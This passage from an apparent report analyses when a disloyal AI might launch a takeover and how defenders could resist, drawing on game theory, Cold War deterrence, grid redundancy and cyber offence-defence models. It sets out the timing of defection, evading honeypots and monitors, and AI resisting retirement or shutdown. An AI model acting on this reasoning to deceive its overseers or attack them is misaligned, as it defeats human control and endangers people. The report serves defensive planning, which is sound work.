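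The rule can mislead when a big improvement is more than a month away. Suppose the odds will stay at 40% for two months and then jump to 80% in the third, when an army hands the AI its drones. An AI that looked only one month ahead would attack now, but one that looked three months ahead would wait, because waiting for the jump is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 80%, or about 58%. Axelrod noted that governments can sometimes write a treaty in stages so that breaking it is never especially tempting. People could likewise hand over responsibilities in small steps. If the odds rose from 40% by only three points a month, waiting would be worth 38.7%, less than attacking now, and the AI would have no reason to hold back until it was stronger.

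The rule also treats discovery, retirement and defeat as equally bad, and assumes that the AI gets nothing from continuing to obey. Matthew Barnett argues that an AI doing well under the law would want much better odds before defecting. The AI might also misjudge its odds. An overconfident AI would attack too early and probably lose, while a cautious one could stay hidden long after it should have acted under the rule.

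### Striking because the other side might

Fear can also make someone strike early. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) analysed whether two rational sides could reason their way into a war that neither wants. He imagined an armed householder who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would gladly let him. But each may shoot first because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

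The more a side gains by striking first, the less certain it needs to be that the other is about to attack. Suppose each side values peace at 1, a war it starts at 0.6 and a war the other side starts at 0.1. Each should attack if it thinks the chance that the other is about to attack is more than about 44%. If both sides instead have forces that would survive a first strike, so that starting the war is worth only 0.3 and being attacked is worth 0.25, each should hold back unless it is more than 93% sure that the other is about to attack.

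People and an AI they suspect could each have a reason to act before the other. An AI that expects people to switch it off next week may attack at odds it would otherwise refuse. People who realise this have a reason to switch it off at the first suspicion, which gives a disloyal AI a reason to attack even earlier. A loyal AI would let people switch it off, so only disloyal AIs, or ones that protect themselves for some other reason, can cause this escalation. In the 100-unit example, the operators would be wise to shut down the 20 doubtful units all at once, because shutting them down one by one would warn the remaining disloyal units.

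### Counting what is left after the first blow

During the early Cold War, many Western strategists assumed that nuclear weapons on both sides would automatically prevent a war. Albert Wohlstetter, who worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, argued that having the weapons was not enough. In 1954 he and a colleague warned in RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that a vulnerable bomber force was "an urgent invitation" to attack. Wohlstetter (1958) developed the argument for a wider public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. The following year, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article of the same title summed up his point that deterrence depends on what a country would have left after an attack, not on what it has beforehand.

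Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliating force would have to clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to strike back, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy its targets. A force with an 80% chance of clearing each hurdle would have only about a 26% chance of clearing all six. Defenders' AI would face much the same hurdles, and the order to respond might have to travel over a network that the attacker runs.

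*The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the example of a country that needs 100 missiles left after an attack in order to retaliate, where each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying the one it is aimed at. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs to fire slightly more than 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A lower limit on missiles can therefore make a first strike easier.

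Something similar could happen if governments limited AI to make takeover less likely. The limit would leave fewer potential attackers, but it might also leave so few defending systems that one attack could disable nearly all of them. But Schelling's arithmetic assumes that one missile destroys at most one other. An input that breaks every copy of a model violates that assumption, so his result holds only for defenders that fail separately.

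The Defense Post (2024) concludes that the Cold War balance was less delicate than Wohlstetter feared, because from 1960 the United States deployed Minuteman missiles in hardened underground silos and Polaris missiles in submarines that were hard to find. But the United States had to build these systems, and *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960) describes the ability to strike back after a well-coordinated surprise attack as neither automatic nor easy. This history supports the view that a balance is possible, but only if somebody pays for it before the attack.

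The comparison is limited because nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment, and an AI might not care about punishment if it expected people to retire it anyway. A defence that survives the first strike would still discourage such an AI by lowering its chance of winning, which is what the waiting rule depends on.

### Surprises that won the opening and lost the war

In his 1982 book *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts found that the victims of twentieth-century surprise attacks had usually been warned, and that the problem was mostly how their leaders responded. The signs were ambiguous, no attack had followed earlier alarms, and preparing was expensive and might provoke an attack. Leaders put off the decision until it was too late, much as OpenAI continued testing despite warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Betts also found that surprise usually worked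 at the start of a war, and he advised defence planners to prepare for fighting after being surprised instead of counting on a timely response.

Pearl Harbor shows both the strength of surprise and its limits. On 7 December 1941, American radar operators in Hawaii reported a large formation of aircraft about an hour before the attack, but the duty officer took it for American bombers due that day. Japanese aircraft then sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour. But the American aircraft carriers were at sea, six of the battleships eventually returned to service, and Japan could not reach the shipyards that built the rest of the fleet. Six months later Japan lost four carriers at Midway and never regained the advantage.

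In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israel had partly mobilised in May, at great expense, for an attack that did not come. When Egyptian troops gathered again in the autumn, they appeared to be on another exercise. Egyptian forces crossed the Suez Canal within hours and overran the line of forts on the other side. Israel then called up its reservists and pushed the Syrians back beyond their starting line. By the end of the month it had also crossed the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army. Both attackers failed militarily, but Egypt recovered the Sinai peninsula in the later peace treaty, which shows that an attacker with limited aims can be defeated and still end up better off.

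Some opening attacks do decide a war. On the first morning of the war of June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and Egypt's army then had to fight in the open desert without air cover. Egypt had no reserve aircraft and pilots that it could bring into action within the war's six days. The war differed from 1941 less in the size of the first attack than in whether the victim could recover before the attacker finished.

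This suggests judging an opening blow by an embedded AI system by whether the defenders could recover in time. In the 100-unit example, the defenders had 15 working units left against 30. If people could restore five units a week and the attacker stayed the same size, the defenders would draw level in three weeks. If the attacker also gained five units a week, they would never catch up. Three weeks might be long enough to recover from network failures, but not from an attack that began with a pathogen or with drones over every capital.

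An embedded AI system could also have an advantage that Japan lacked, because it might already run the defender's shipyards. In 1973 Israel recovered by calling up its reservists, moving them to the front and supplying them there. An army that had automated all three tasks with one model could lose them all at once. The opening move is therefore most likely to be decisive when the defector controls the means of recovery as well as the first line of defence. How much stops working when the system withdraws, and how quickly defenders can replace it, matter as much as the fighting.

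### What might hurry an AI attacker

AI systems may be less willing to wait than governments are, because companies replace their models quickly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol within two months of the Hugging Face attack. A model that expects its developer to retire it next month, and that cares only about what it can do itself, has no later chance to wait for. It might attack even with a 5% chance of success. Most such attempts would fail, and they would happen while the models were still weak enough to contain.

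This pressure is weaker if the model expects its successor to want the same things. Bostrom pointed out that an AI might accept being switched off if it thought its developers would give the next system similar goals. The "chance of lasting" in the waiting rule would then be the chance that the goal lasts. If each successor inherits the goal nine times in ten, monthly replacement is no worse for the AI than the 10% risk in the example. A model that helps to train its successor, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, could make the successor more likely to inherit its goal.

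Organizations may also be slower to replace AI systems that are built into their operations. A chatbot company can switch models overnight, but a port or hospital that has thoroughly tested one model has reasons to keep it for years. The systems with the most control might therefore be able to wait the longest before defecting.

A disloyal model is also more likely to be exposed when thousands of copies are running. If each copy has a 0.1% chance per month of doing something rash that exposes the model, the chance of exposure in a given month is about 9.5% with 100 copies and 63% with 1,000. These figures hold only if the copies act independently. Copies of one model may all be rash or all be careful, so a very careful model could run a million copies without being exposed. The copies in July did not all behave the same way, which is mildly encouraging for defenders.

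A failed attempt by one AI would make later attempts by others harder, but only if people changed what they do in response. China's export ban made things harder in this way for anyone else hoping to use rare earths as China had. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30% of publicly known software flaws were still unpatched a month later. If defenders only repair the damage and carry on, later attackers learn more from the failure than the defenders do.

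Defenders can also make it harder for an AI to choose the right moment. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the attacker knows the current stakes exactly. People could stage false opportunities to defect, which security engineers call honeypots, both to deny an AI that knowledge and to see whether it takes them. If nine out of ten apparent openings are traps, an opening that looks 80% likely to succeed has only an 8% chance of success. The method gets weaker as models get better at recognising tests. Convincingly faking command of an army would also be much harder than faking a software company's files.

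### The cost of being ready every day

Because a defector needs to be ready only once, at a time it chooses, defenders have to stay ready for as long as it might wait. Suppose full readiness ties up a tenth of the defenders' AI. If a defector waits two years, the defenders lose the equivalent of more than two months of all their AI's work, and in the meantime managers can argue for cutting the budget. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of days would also produce about 36 of them in two years, and operators who had investigated them all would find it hard to treat the next alarm as real.

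Defenders could instead let their AI respond before anyone has checked whether an attack is real. Schelling thought that high alert makes accidental war more likely, because people and machines under pressure are more prone to mistakes and false alarms. An automated defence that cut off a loyal system running a power grid would do some of the damage an attacker wanted. If several countries had such defences, one country's response to a false alarm could look like an attack to the others.

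Some defences avoid much of this problem because they work even when nobody is alert. An air filter or a program with a sound proof of security works as well on a public holiday as on a working day, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting. Carlsmith and Buterin both favour such defences for other reasons. Armies, investigators and teams that restore failed systems have to stay alert, and a patient defector could watch their schedules. Defenders can vary those schedules unpredictably and keep a reserve that the AI they are guarding against neither plans nor supplies.

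## Replacing the work of systems that stop

How much harm an AI system does by withdrawing depends on how much of its work other AI can take over, how quickly, and what people have to leave undone. The 100-unit example assigned 10 of the defenders' units to replacing lost work, which was probably too few. By then the defenders had lost 75 units, and if all 75 had been doing useful work, 65 units of work went undone.

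### Surviving the loss of the largest supplier

Electricity grids have a similar problem, because power stations fail without warning and customers notice within seconds. Grid operators follow the N−1 rule, which requires a grid with N large components, such as power stations and transmission lines, to keep working when any one of them fails. The operators therefore need enough reserve to replace the largest power station.

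Backup that covers a single loss isn't always enough. On 9 August 2019 lightning struck a power line in England, and an offshore wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators lost output almost together. The grid lost more than the roughly 1,000 megawatts the operator had reserves to cover. Automatic equipment then cut off about a million customers to save everyone else's supply. They had power again within about 45 minutes.

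For AI, the main concern is losing a whole model family rather than a data centre, because every copy may stop for the same reason. Suppose one family does 40 of 100 units of work, and the others do 60 but could do 25% more. They could take over 15 units, leaving 25 undone. To cover all 40, they would need enough spare capacity to do 67% more work than they do now (40 divided by 60).

| Largest family's share of 100 units | Headroom the others need for full cover | Units left undone if they have 25% |
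|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 0 |
| 20 | 25% | 0 |
| 30 | 43% | 12.5 |
| 40 | 67% | 25 |
| 60 | 150% | 50 |

With 25% headroom, the N−1 rule fails if one family does more than a fifth of the work. Three companies had 88% of the business market in 2025, so at least one had more than 29%. If that company's models had stopped, its competitors would have needed at least 41% headroom to replace them.

A gap of 25 units matters less if people can choose which work to drop. Suppose 40% of all work can wait. Then 24 of the 40 units that stopped are urgent, and the spare capacity covers only 15 of them. The other families are doing 24 units of work that can wait, and suspending nine of those would free enough capacity for the remaining urgent work. Somebody would need the authority to interrupt one customer's work for another's, which an ordinary contract with an AI company is unlikely to provide.

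AI companies also use a lot of computing power to train new models, and could divert some of it in an emergency, so headroom need not sit idle. But using up the headroom leaves the defenders exposed. If the other 60 units come from three equal families, each would now be running at its full capacity of 25 units. If a second family stopped, another 25 units would be lost and nobody could replace any of them.

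### Four things a replacement needs

A replacement needs computing power, access rights, knowledge of the task, and users who trust it enough to act on what it produces. A shortage of any one of these can hold up the work. The access rights are the passwords, permissions and sometimes security clearances needed to run what the old system ran. Much of the knowledge may be in instructions and custom software written around the old model.

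Suppose there is a 60% chance that a replacement already has access to any given piece of the stopped work, a 60% chance that it knows the task and a 60% chance that users will accept it. If these chances are independent, only about 22% of the work, or nine of the 40 units, could move on the first day, although there is computing power for 15. At 80% each, these conditions would allow about 20 units to move, so computing power would again be the limit.

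Computing power may be the easiest of the four to recover. If people still control the machines that ran the withdrawn model, they can load another developer's model onto them, as long as it runs on those chips. The other model families then need little spare computing capacity. This would not work if the defector kept control of its machines.

### Seven months to remove Claude

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, spent most of 2026 replacing Claude, Anthropic's model family. The department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reproduces the instructions that followed. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using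 Anthropic's products and gave those that relied on them, including the department, six months to phase them out. In early March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Claude from all their systems.

At the time, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Exceptions were possible only for critical work that had no viable alternative. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, later said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

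Access to military networks was one obstacle. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for military networks could take 12 to 18 months (Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026)). Anthropic's clearance to support secret projects had taken 18 months.

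Another difficulty was replacing task knowledge. The military uses Maven, a system run by Palantir, to analyse intelligence and choose targets. Many of Maven's automated steps had been built with Anthropic's coding tool. Military Times carried a Reuters report in which a source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

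Trust was a problem too. One contractor complained that xAI's model Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff moved slowly because they expected the dispute to end and Claude to return. Computing power doesn't come up as an obstacle in any of these accounts.

Lawsuits added uncertainty but did not stop the removal. The California court blocked the government's orders in March but left the department free to change suppliers. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a parallel order, partly because the judges did not want to force an unwanted supplier on the military during a war (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The court upheld that order by two votes to one on 25 September (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

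On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the president's order and more than five weeks after the original deadline. But several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). They described Claude as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as smooth, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have preferred the old arrangement.

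Even on the slower account, the department finished in well under the 12 to 18 months the contractor had feared. Reluctance and the hope of a settlement explain some of the delay, so the technical work alone probably took less than seven months. But Claude kept working the whole time, a great advantage that the department would not have in a real withdrawal. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. This protects the military if a supplier walks away, but it would not help if the model itself stopped cooperating.

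### Agencies that switched in days

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems within a week of the order, and a spokesman told FedScoop that the roughly 100 engineers who had been using them for coding had moved to alternatives "easily". The State Department switched its internal chatbot from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in about the same time, though the new model's training data ended 13 months earlier (Defense One (2026)). A source told FedScoop that the episode vindicated the decision to build the chatbot on several models.

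Other agencies had prepared less. On 2 March, while preparing to disable Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to find out what depended on it. The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

These cases, which went fairly well, are the closest to a sudden withdrawal because the agencies had almost no warning. But chatbots and coding assistants are easy to replace, because a person reads each answer and can work without the assistant for a few days. A model's usefulness also depends on its access. One defence official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems, where AI agents could not get into an inbox.

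Cursor, a popular coding tool, has had longer to prepare. After SpaceX bought the company that makes it, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that this was the longest notice its contract provided, and that Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

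Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of its customers, and an Anthropic co-founder said his company would keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor (Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). By the N−1 arithmetic, the other models need only about 5% headroom to cover the loss. Developers who want OpenAI's models can also reach them with their own accounts or through cloud companies (International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). In early October the cut-off was still five weeks away, and the two companies had been in talks. The loss poses little risk to Cursor mainly because it already offered several companies' models. Losing the one that most of its customers use would be much harder to cover.

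### Switching without warning

Supporters of the symmetry objection have a good point that general models are much easier to substitute for one another than specialised workers are. If a country's air traffic controllers all resigned, it could not quickly retrain its accountants to replace them. But competing companies' language models can all write software, summarise reports and search records, so one can replace another without years of training. The Treasury's engineers needed only days to make the switch. Once a replacement can do a job in one office, copies of it can do the same job in a thousand others.

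But all of these switches happened while the old model still worked or while the alternatives had room, and usually both. A large, sudden withdrawal would be harder, partly because the withdrawn model's customers would all move at once and could overload the services they moved to. This may have happened on a small scale on 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT went down for several hours and two alternatives, Claude and Perplexity, had trouble the same day. Journalists suggested that ChatGPT's users had overloaded them, though the companies did not confirm it.

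The old model would also be unavailable to consult. The Pentagon's contractors could read the instructions they had written for Claude and compare a new model's answers with Claude's, but an AI that had run a freight network for years might hold the only record of which customers had special arrangements. If it meant to do harm, it could delete or falsify that record. Users would also have less reason to trust the replacement after just watching a similar system defect.

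Some delays would shrink in a real emergency. Nobody would put off switching in the hope that the old model would return, and officials might waive a year of certification. Hugging Face changed models in the middle of its July investigation because it had to. But certification exists to catch faulty or disloyal systems, so waiving it would increase the risk of installing another such system.

Grid operators cover sudden losses partly with spinning reserve, the unused capacity of power stations that are already running and connected. The equivalent for AI would be to give a model from a second developer a tenth of each important job every day. That model would already have the access rights, its operators would know what mistakes it tends to make, and most of its instructions would be up to date. If the main model stopped, the second would mostly need more computing power.

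Using a second supplier's system as a backup costs more than relying on one supplier, and it gives another system access to everything important, which is a risk if that system is disloyal too. Companies would also have to test the backup. Netflix shuts down its own servers at random during working hours to make sure the others can take over, and a port or hospital could do the same with its main AI model for an hour. Engineers would learn from every failure, but an AI that chose when to withdraw would probably do so at a worse time than the one they picked for the test.

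## Whether attack or defence gains when both sides have AI

In the 100-unit example, the defenders ended with 15 units against 30. They could still hold out if overcoming one unit of defence took more than two units of attack. Political scientists call this comparison the offence-defence balance, and they debated how to measure it long before anyone applied it to AI.

### What the balance measures

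The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea of an offence-defence balance in an influential 1978 article. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that he separated two questions: how far spending on attack goes compared with spending on defence, and how much a side gains by moving first. Most later writers have concentrated on spending. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to take territory from a defender who has deployed $1 million of forces, the balance is three to one.

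Critics argue that scholars have no agreed definition of the offence-defence balance and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann wrote partly to answer them, but governments have certainly misjudged the balance. Before 1914, many European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns helped defenders hold their ground, and enormous numbers of soldiers died.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton studied Stuxnet, a cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, and questioned the common belief that hacking favours the attacker. She argued that analysts should count what an operation is worth to each side as well as what it costs, and that the balance depends heavily on how capable the organisations are. She also found that attackers lose some of their advantage when the target is physical machinery instead of an information network.

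Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the ratio of attack to defence spending needed for an attack to succeed can change as both sides spend more. If an attacker spending $3 million beats a defender spending $1 million, an attacker spending $6 million may not beat a defender spending $2 million. A wall along half a border does little good because the attacker can go round it, so a defender that doubles its spending and finishes the wall gets much more than twice the protection.

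### Why equal growth can help the attacker first

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a model of an invasion. An army can attack at any of ten points along a border, and no more than one division can usefully fight at each. To break through, the attacker has to lose twice as many troops as the defender has at that point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

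If each side has one division, the attacker sends its whole division against a tenth of a division, loses a fifth of a division and gets 0.8 through. The attacker gets 1.2 divisions through when each side has two or three, 0.8 when each has four, and none when each has five. At first, larger armies let the attacker exploit bigger gaps, but eventually the defender has enough troops to leave no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France may not have reached this point in 1940. It had not extended the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost.

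Growth eventually favours the defence only if the defender can fully cover every point and a fully covered point will hold. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI to make this kind of growth much more common, because software is cheap to copy and robots may become cheap too.

### A model with 100 flaws

Software flaws can follow the same pattern. A zero day is a flaw that the software's developers and users don't know about, and an attacker has one whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate how many zero days an attacker can expect to have. The model below, invented for this report, borrows their approach to calculate the chance that the attacker has at least one.

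Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each flaw with probability a and the defender finds each with probability d, independently of each other, and the defender immediately fixes everything it finds. The chance that the attacker has at least one flaw to use is

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))<sup>100</sup>

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Flaws that only the attacker has, on average | Chance of at least one |
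|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 9% |

When both sides' tools improve from poor to good, the defender becomes much less safe. The tools have to find 99% of flaws before the defender is as safe as it was at the start, and 99.9% before it is reasonably secure. If only the attacker has the better tool, the attacker's chance of success is 63% again, so a small lag by the defender undoes the whole gain.

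The last two rows also show that the attacker's final improvement hardly matters. Against a defender that finds 99% of flaws, the attacker succeeds 63% of the time whether it finds 99% or 99.9%. An attacker that finds only half the flaws still succeeds 39% of the time. A lag is therefore dangerous mainly because it delays the defender's improvement.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that highly optimised tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender, because a flaw that both sides know about is no longer a zero day. A defender can therefore benefit from hunting for bugs with the same AI model as the attacker, since it will tend to find the flaws the attacker would have used, provided it reports them. However, a monitor that runs on the attacker's model may overlook the same things as the attacker, so defenders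 might want a different developer's model to check for disloyalty, and several models, including the attacker's, to look for bugs.

### How far behind defenders can be

In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether defenders could still protect themselves if they were six months behind. Kokotajlo also wrote there that offence generally beats defence "for AI-related stuff". He wants governments to jointly regulate the development of artificial general intelligence, and thinks this could work even if he is right about offence.

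Defenders who depend on open models are already some way behind, as Hugging Face was with GLM-5.2 in July. The effect of a six-month lag depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 89 days, as METR measured, a defender six months behind has AI that can complete tasks only about a quarter as long as the attacker's AI can.

The 100-flaw model gives a rough idea of how much harm such a delay might do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI starts by missing 50% of flaws and that this share halves every three months. If both sides keep pace, the defenders need 27 months to bring the attacker's chance of success below 10%. If the defenders are six months behind, they need 33. The lag makes the dangerous period about a fifth longer, but even without it an attacker would have good opportunities for more than two years.

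The figures assume that defenders stay six months behind and that nobody uses that time to do something irreversible. If the lag kept growing, as Vitalik Buterin worried it might, safety would take much longer to reach. Every software update also adds new flaws, so defenders would have to use the tools before each release as well as on old code.

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) use a mathematical model to study attacks on an AI system and its defences. They show that defenders will eventually block every attack if the number of possible attacks is finite, each remaining attack always has some chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. But they distinguish blocking each attack eventually from blocking all attacks at one time. If defenders have a 10% chance each month of finding and fixing each remaining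 flaw, a program that starts with 100 flaws will still have about one left after 44 months.

Kokotajlo and Davidson may both be right, but about different attacks. A system that could win by hacking alone might need only a few days' lead, because it can copy and run its tools immediately. A system that needs drone factories has to build them or wait for people to build them, which gives defenders time to catch up. The lead an attacker needs is therefore shortest for attacks that require the least equipment.

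### What AI has done for attackers and defenders

AI has become good at both finding and fixing software flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched large programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of them and patched 43.

The following spring Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within a couple of months. Anthropic said the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). These figures come from the company itself, which has an interest in showing that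 its model is powerful and that it handles the model responsibly.

A head start like this can help a lot. In the 100-flaw model, a defender that finds 99% of flaws has a 61% chance of keeping out an attacker that finds only half, but if they swapped tools, the attacker would almost certainly get in. The head start is temporary, though. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, perhaps including some who would not use them carefully.

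The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes attackers' use of AI as contributing to faster and larger attacks, including credential theft and attacks through software suppliers. So far AI has mostly sped up existing methods. According to the report, nobody knows how much AI has increased the number of attacks, because defenders may be detecting more of them.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders, because defenders' tools find flaws but are bad at predicting which ones attackers will exploit. Attackers using AI don't have to be expert hackers, and those who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. The paper's remedy is to give defenders their own hacking agents, so they can see which attacks would work and deal with those first.

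The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on attack ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete many steps, from breaking in to taking control. These tests show how far an attacker could get before anyone responded. They don't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because the ranges have lacked live defenders, and an agent that triggers every alarm can still get full marks if it reaches its target. A better test would put an attacking model against a defending model with similar computing power, then repeat the contest with a defending model one generation behind.

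### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic wrote in May that progress in security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, but now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch the ones AI had found. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reported that by 22 May Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, of which only 97 (about 6%) had confirmed fixes. Some of those reports were only weeks old, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without confirming it. Even so, the contrast with DARPA's contest is large. AI there was finished once it had written a patch, but a real maintainer has to check that the flaw exists, make sure the patch breaks nothing else and release it, and then every user has to install it.

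Attackers can get in during any of these delays. In 2017, attackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. They got in through a flaw whose fix had become available about two months earlier.

In the 100-flaw model, the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. Suppose both sides find 99.9% of flaws, but the defender fixes only 99% of those it finds before the attack. The attacker's chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw rises from 10% to 67%. So slow patching can do as much damage as falling behind in AI, and a better model for finding flaws would not solve that problem.

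Delays can also grow sharply as a team nears its capacity. If flaws arrive at random and a team can fix ten a week on average, a simple queueing formula gives an average delay of half a week when eight arrive each week, two weeks when 9.5 arrive and ten weeks when 9.9 do. If 12 arrive each week, the backlog keeps growing by about two a week. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) builds a larger model of this kind, in which overloaded teams also get worse at choosing what to fix first. It concludes that finding flaws faster isn't enough, and that defenders also need more repair capacity, fewer exposed systems and looser connections between them.

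Slow discovery of flaws can limit the defence even when patching is fast enough. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a flaw that attracts more attackers the longer it stays open, and treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. In one of its scenarios, patching improves enough, but attackers multiply faster than defenders can discover flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) compares AI that makes both sides four times as fast with AI that helps only attackers, and finds that successful attacks rise disproportionately when only attackers benefit. The researchers chose the numbers in both models, so the results show what to measure but not which side is ahead.

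AI can also waste defenders' time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes plausible but false security reports that a language model writes in seconds and an expert may take days to review. Overworked maintainers might also accept a patch that hides a new flaw. The paper cites research in which such attacks cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them, and automated defences caught around 62%. At that rate, if the checks were independent, an attacker who submitted three bad patches would have about a 76% chance of getting at least one past the automated check. According to the paper, defensive AI might restore the balance in the long run, but attackers can also trick it.

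### Why biology and drones are different

A software developer can send one patch to every computer, but a vaccine has to be given to each person. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But no Western regulator approved a COVID-19 vaccine until December, after months of trials, and vaccinating most adults took much longer. AI might shorten the trials and speed up manufacturing, but it has less room to improve design, which already takes days.

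Garfinkel and Dafoe leave biological attacks for later work, but their conditions suggest why these could keep favouring the attacker. There are too many possible pathogens for defenders to ever make a vaccine against each one. Defences that work against many pathogens at once, such as Buterin's cleaner air, might come closer to covering everything, but they would have to be in place before an attack, and an attacker could plan around them. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, suggested that an AI could design an unusual virus and then sell people filters that stopped every virus except that one. The defenders' main protection would be to buy filters whose workings they understand, from suppliers the attacker doesn't control.

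Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth in missile and interceptor numbers to keep helping the attacker. If one interceptor meets each missile and stops it 70% of the time, and 80% of the missiles that get through hit the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors score 2.4 hits on average. A hundred against a hundred score 24, far more than a ship could survive. Extra interceptors wouldn't eventually stop every missile, because they would get in one another's way.

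Swarms of small drones might be different. Defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and each destroy several attackers in turn. If so, enough of them could eventually fill the airspace, though Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain and note that guns might matter more than defending drones. Even if the defence works, defenders have to protect every city, while an attacker can send its whole swarm to one. As in the invasion model, the defenders would need enough drones to leave no gaps.

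### Losing in a single domain

Some people argue that defenders have to hold every domain, because an attacker needs to win in only one. If defenders have an independent 95% chance of holding each of five domains, such as hacking, biology, drones, persuasion and finance, they have only about a 77% chance of holding all five. Strength in one domain doesn't make up for weakness in another, so defenders might stop every hacking attempt and still lose to a pathogen.

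The argument holds only if victory in one domain is enough for a takeover, and often it would not be. A hacker who shut down a country's power grid would cause a disaster but would not have defeated its army. An AI that killed most people with a pathogen would still need machines to run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. A takeover is more likely to need several steps in different domains, and then it is the defenders who need to succeed only once. If they have a 30% chance of blocking each of five steps, the whole plan has about a 17% chance of working.

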